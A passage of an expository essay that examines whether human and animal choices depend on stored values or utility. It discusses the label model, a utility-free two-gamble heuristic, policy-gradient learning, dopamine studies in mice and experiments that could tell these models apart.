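This is the expected utility of the gamble minus the utility of the sure sum, with ψ as the utility function. In the example, it is 0.45 minus 0.5. An economist who gave the three sums utilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 would predict the same choice as the model for this gamble and every other. The numbers are also cardinal. If 2 had a value of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the order of the three sums would be the same, but she would take the gamble.

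Srivastava and colleagues themselves call the formula "a basic expected utility calculation" and remark that the shape of their curve in effect turns the worth of money into a classical utility function. So their model has no stored value for each sum of money and no fixed scale, but it still uses a number that serves the same function as utility.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that this equivalence holds more generally. The expected utility of a lottery can be read as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. In the example, the other lottery is a random draw from the sums she remembers. The gamble has a 45% chance of beating it, and the sure 2 a 50% chance. The translation also works in the other direction, because any increasing utility function with an upper and a lower limit can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and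 treated as the distribution of some benchmark.

Somebody who wants to beat a random benchmark therefore chooses exactly like somebody who maximises expected utility. The label model may still describe the mind correctly, since tracking how common sums of money are is different from sensing how good they are. But researchers can't tell from choices between gambles which of the two a person is doing unless they also know which sums she has come across.

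### What the fit to 35 experiments shows

Srivastava and colleagues tested the formula on 35 published experiments, which combined seven probabilities of winning with five levels of average payout. Between 70 and 100 people took part in each. In 34 of the 35, the model predicted the share of people who gambled to within one standard deviation.

The formula's results also depend on fitted numbers and added assumptions. Srivastava and colleagues fitted three numbers that set the shape of the Pareto curve. From earlier research, they took a curve for distorting probabilities and an estimate of how much people differ in that distortion. They also assumed that a quarter of all choices are random, because this gave the best fit to the most extreme results.

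The predictions depend heavily on the variation between people that Srivastava and colleagues borrowed. The 1,000 simulated people apparently all shared one curve for money and differed only in how they distorted probabilities. If they had distorted them equally, they would all have had the same favourite in each experiment. Because a quarter of choices were random, the predicted share who gambled would then have been either 12.5% or 87.5%. Every predicted share in between comes from the borrowed variation.

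The fit is also closer than one would expect even from a true model. Sampling error alone should put about 11 of the 35 results, rather than one, more than one standard deviation from the correct prediction. Fitting the parameters to the data can absorb some of that error, especially if the same people answered several of the questions.

An ordinary utility function with the same curve would fit exactly as well, because the formula would be the same. The label model explains the curve differently. If it is right, the curve should change with the sums a person has come across, but the 35 experiments couldn't test this because nobody recorded which sums the participants had seen.

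### Different rules that produce the same choices

Some rules avoid computing a value for either option and still choose as if they had done so. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, proved this for choices between two gambles that each pay a prize or nothing. Their rule has three steps:

1. Divide the difference between the two probabilities by their average.
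2. Do the same for the two prizes.
3. Find which of these relative differences is larger, and take the gamble that is better in that respect.

Suppose one gamble is an 80% chance of $10 and the other a 50% chance of $20. The probabilities differ by 46% of their average and the prizes by 67%, so the person goes by the prizes and takes the $20 gamble. That gamble also pays more on average ($10 compared with $8). If the larger prize were $14, the prizes would differ by 33%, so the person would go by the probabilities and take the 80% chance, which again pays more on average ($8 compared with $7).

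This always happens. Write the probabilities as P + p and P − p, and the prizes as R + r and R − r, so that P and R are the averages. The first gamble pays more on average if

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

which simplifies to p/P + r/R > 0. When one gamble has the better odds and the other the bigger prize, p and r have opposite signs, and whichever relative difference is larger decides the matter. So if people made no errors, no quantity of data on which gamble they took could reveal whether they had multiplied probabilities by prizes or used the rule.

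Piantadosi and Hayden extended the result to people who value money nonlinearly, distort probabilities or discount delayed rewards by replacing the prize R in the rule with f(R), a measure of how good the prize is. Most economists would call f a utility function. Piantadosi and Hayden use "utility" only for the overall worth of a gamble. Their rule avoids utility in that sense, but it still uses f to value the prize, which is part of what utility does.

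In the model for options with many attributes, the person takes the difference on each attribute, adds the differences up and checks whether the total is above zero. She never works out how good either option is, but she does need a common scale for advantages, because she can't add a difference in price to a difference in quality unless both are in the same units. Most of the participants in Mezzadri and Woodford's experiment with pairs of numbers did something similar when they kept a running total of how far one side was ahead.

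The three-step rule has trouble with more than two options. Suppose someone can choose a 90% chance of $10, a 50% chance of $20 or an 80% chance of $18. The last has the highest average payout, but it has neither the highest probability nor the biggest prize, so a rule that picks the gamble that is best on one of these measures will never select it. Piantadosi and Hayden acknowledge this limit. The person could get round it by comparing the gambles two at a time and keeping the winner, since the rule would pick the gamble with the higher average payout in each comparison.

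They use their rule to show that a good fit between choices and a utility model is poor evidence of how people choose, and that brain recordings can mislead in the same way. They do not think that people generally follow the rule. They simulated many pairs of gambles and recorded only the difference that the rule would use for each pair, either in probability or in prize. This difference correlated at 0.83 with the difference in average payout, so a neuron that tracked it would look like one that compares values. A brain scanner, which averages over many neurons, could also pick up an apparent value signal from a region where each neuron tracked only probability or only prize.

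How people gather information may be more revealing. According to Hayden and Niv, laboratory participants who can uncover one fact at a time tend to look at one attribute across all the options before moving on to the next attribute. This counts against the view that people value one option fully before turning to another. But the employer in decision field theory also considers one attribute at a time, and she still ends up with a total for each candidate.

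Errors could also help distinguish the models. If someone compares average payouts with a constant amount of noise, multiplying every prize by ten should make her errors much rarer, because the payouts are then ten times as far apart. If she uses the three-step rule, her error rate should stay the same, because the relative differences do not change. But imprecise coding on a logarithmic scale also predicts no change, and Khaw and colleagues found almost none in their students.

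Sripada concedes that people who use a rule of thumb don't choose between the options directly by value, but thinks they use value earlier, to decide which rule to follow. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed that people learn from experience how well each strategy works for each kind of problem, weighing its accuracy against the time it takes. Their model did better than three simpler ones in tests with four learning scenarios, though Sripada does not consider the evidence decisive. Even if the model is right, it concerns the value of methods of choosing. A shopper could know that "buy the second cheapest" generally serves her well without assigning any value to the bottle she buys.

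### Learning what to do without learning what things are worth

In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argue for models in which people store no values for their options and learn only tendencies to act. Researchers call these policy-gradient models, because the person adjusts her policy (how likely she is to take each action) in the direction that would bring more reward. Bennett and colleagues reviewed behavioural and neural findings that they think such models explain more simply than models in which people compare learned values.

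After each action, its tendency changes by

learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (1 − probability of taking that action)

*Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* describes a version, for judgements about a stimulus, that uses the reward without subtracting the average. The last factor makes the changes small for actions the person already takes nearly every time.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and she is equally likely to press either of two buttons. If she presses the left one and gets 1 more than average, her tendency to press it rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If she gets 10 more than average, it rises by 0.5. In the usual version, her tendency to press the right button falls by the same amount, and a logistic rule converts the gap between the two tendencies into a probability. Her chance of pressing the left button next time is then 52.5% after the small reward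 and 73% after the large one.

Some evidence suggests that animals learn this way. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared the two kinds of learning in nine mice that were getting better at collecting a reward after a signal. A policy-gradient model fitted the mice's behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. But the mice were learning how to prepare and react, not choosing between goods, so the result provides little evidence about how people choose goods such as wine.

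Neurons that represent such tendencies are easy to mistake for neurons that represent values. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that standard analyses can classify a neuron as representing the value of an action when it represents the probability of taking it. This can happen even if the animal learned that probability without computing any values.

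Yonatan Loewenstein, one of the two (and not the Loewenstein of the anchoring experiments), nevertheless doubts that policy-gradient learners do without value. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue that these learners need value to learn, though not to act. In the example with two buttons, each press brings its reward at once, so the learner needs only the reward. Fox and Loewenstein think the many experiments like this have given the misleading impression that learning doesn't require value.

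Suppose instead that a rat in a maze gets one pellet immediately if it turns left, while turning right gets it nothing at first but leads to five pellets further on. If only the immediate reward counted, the rat would learn to turn left. To learn the better route, it has to credit the right turn with all the reward that followed. That total is an estimate of the action's value, which the rat can discard after using it to adjust its tendencies.

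This also weakens the argument that policy-gradient models are simpler. They may have fewer parameters, but they have to remember a whole sequence of actions and rewards before updating, whereas a model that stores values can update them after every step.

Fox and Loewenstein mention an exception in a footnote. In some versions, the rat keeps a fading trace of each recent action, and each pellet strengthens these actions in proportion to their traces, so the rat never computes a total. They reply that one could still derive the value mathematically from these quantities. But an observer's ability to calculate a value doesn't show that the rat calculates it, just as a researcher can build a loudness scale for listeners who only ever compare tones. These versions seem to avoid values for actions altogether, although they still depend on the size of each reward.

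Sripada goes further than Fox and Loewenstein and counts policy-gradient learning as evidence for a common currency of value. One of his arguments is that a fully learned policy conveys information about value, because it identifies the actions that bring the most reward. This does not meet his own definition, which requires a currency to represent how much better one option is than another. The rat can know that the right turn is best without knowing whether it is better by one pellet or by four.

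His other argument is stronger. A learner that gets food from one action and safety from another has to adjust its tendency to take each action by a suitable amount, so it needs a common measure of the two rewards. Hayden and Niv accept that adding up different kinds of reward requires a common currency, though they deny that it must have the consistency economists expect of utility. The disagreement is then mostly about whether people use this common measure when they learn or when they choose. A quantity used only in learning still puts different rewards on one scale, as utility does, but it isn't an inner value in the sense that matters here, because the person doesn't consult it when she chooses.

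### Where the size of a reward comes from

A learner could avoid this common measure by ignoring how good the results are and repeating what it has done before. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a signal in mice that works this way. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to one side for a reward if most of the tones were low, and to the other if most were high. Dopamine at the rear of the striatum on one side of the brain rose when a mouse moved towards the other side. The rise shrank as the mouse got used to making that movement after that sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

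When the researchers triggered the release of dopamine there, the mice became more likely to repeat the action they had just paired with the sound. This makes the signal a good candidate for learning without value. But Greenstreet and colleagues found, in simulations and experiments, that the signal could not by itself teach the mice to seek rewards. It strengthened habits started by a second dopamine signal, which does respond to reward.

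A chooser who remembers only her past choices, as in Srivastava and Schrater's later version of the label model, has the same problem. Her record can strengthen bad habits as well as good ones, so she needs something else to distinguish them.

So a policy-gradient model needs a source for the size of the reward but doesn't include one. The example with the buttons just assumed rewards of 1 and 10. With food or pain, the body may provide a signal of roughly the right size. With money, the person sees only a number, and each of the main views of preference suggests a different way to turn it into a reward. The reward might come from a stable value she has for each sum, a noisy estimate of the sum's size, or a count of how many remembered sums it exceeds.

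The reward could also come from the label model. If half the sums she has met are below $50, and she judges sums by the formula m / (m + 50), then $20 is worth 0.29 and $200 is worth 0.80. If she uses these figures as rewards, without subtracting an average, the larger prize changes her tendency 2.8 times as much as the smaller one, rather than ten times as much. Or she might register only whether she did better than the alternative, in which case doing better by $1 or by $10 would give her the same reward. Policy-gradient learning is compatible with all of these ways of setting the reward, so it can't replace an account of how people judge amounts.

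### Tests that could separate the models

The label model's most distinctive claim is that new experience of amounts changes what they are worth. Suppose researchers show many sums between 3 and 9 to the person who prefers a sure 2 to an even chance of 10 or 1. Because these sums are smaller than 10 but larger than 2, they raise the worth of 10 and lower the worth of 2. By the formula, she should switch to the gamble once the new sums make up more than one eleventh of all those she remembers. Someone with a fixed utility function shouldn't switch. Nor should someone who learns only tendencies to act, provided the sums merely appear on a screen and she neither chooses nor wins anything.

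Earlier experiments found that people's choices shift with the amounts they see, but in most of them people saw the amounts while making choices. The label model also needs a rule, stated beforehand, for how much recent amounts count, because the few hundred that people see in a laboratory are very few compared with those they see over a lifetime. Imprecise coding also predicts shifts, so a shift alone would not show that the label model is right.

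Prices far below the usual level offer another test. Srivastava and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their prediction about the $100 MacBook remained to be verified. The test needs a guarantee that the computer works and a price drawn at random in front of the buyer, so that she can't infer anything from the price. If she still hesitated more at $100 than at $900, no ordinary utility function could explain it.

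Different people would have to see each price, because if a shop offered the same computer at both prices, everyone would surely take the cheaper one. Even then, the label model's pricing formula could favour the more familiar price, while its rule that more money is better than less favours the cheaper one. Srivastava and colleagues don't explain how a shopper would reconcile the formula with the rule.

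The third kind of test moves people between contexts. Suppose someone sees mostly small sums on a blue screen, half of them below $10, and mostly large sums on a red screen, half below $500. On each screen, she then chooses between a sure $50 and a new gamble, an even chance of $150 or nothing. If she treats the screens as separate contexts and values money by the formula m / (m + k), with k at $10 for blue and $500 for red, she chooses the sure $50 on the blue screen (0.83 to 0.47) and the gamble on the red one (0.12 to 0.09). With a fixed utility function, she would make the same choice on both. Decision by sampling predicts a difference only if the screen's colour affects which amounts come to mind, and the theory does not specify whether it does. If she has learned only tendencies to choose particular options, she has none for the new gamble, except any that carry over from similar ones.

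To test direct learning more closely, researchers could take away a person's favourite option. Suppose four buttons pay 1, 2, 3 and 3, and she tries them all several times before settling on one of the two best. If she has stored their values, she should switch straight to the other button that pays 3 when hers stops working. If she has learned only tendencies to press each button, long practice may have erased the differences between her tendencies for the other three, and she would have to find the best one again by trial and error. That would be good evidence that she had stored no values, unless she had forgotten them. A quick switch would be weaker evidence that she had stored values, because tendencies that are still forming can also reflect which buttons paid more.
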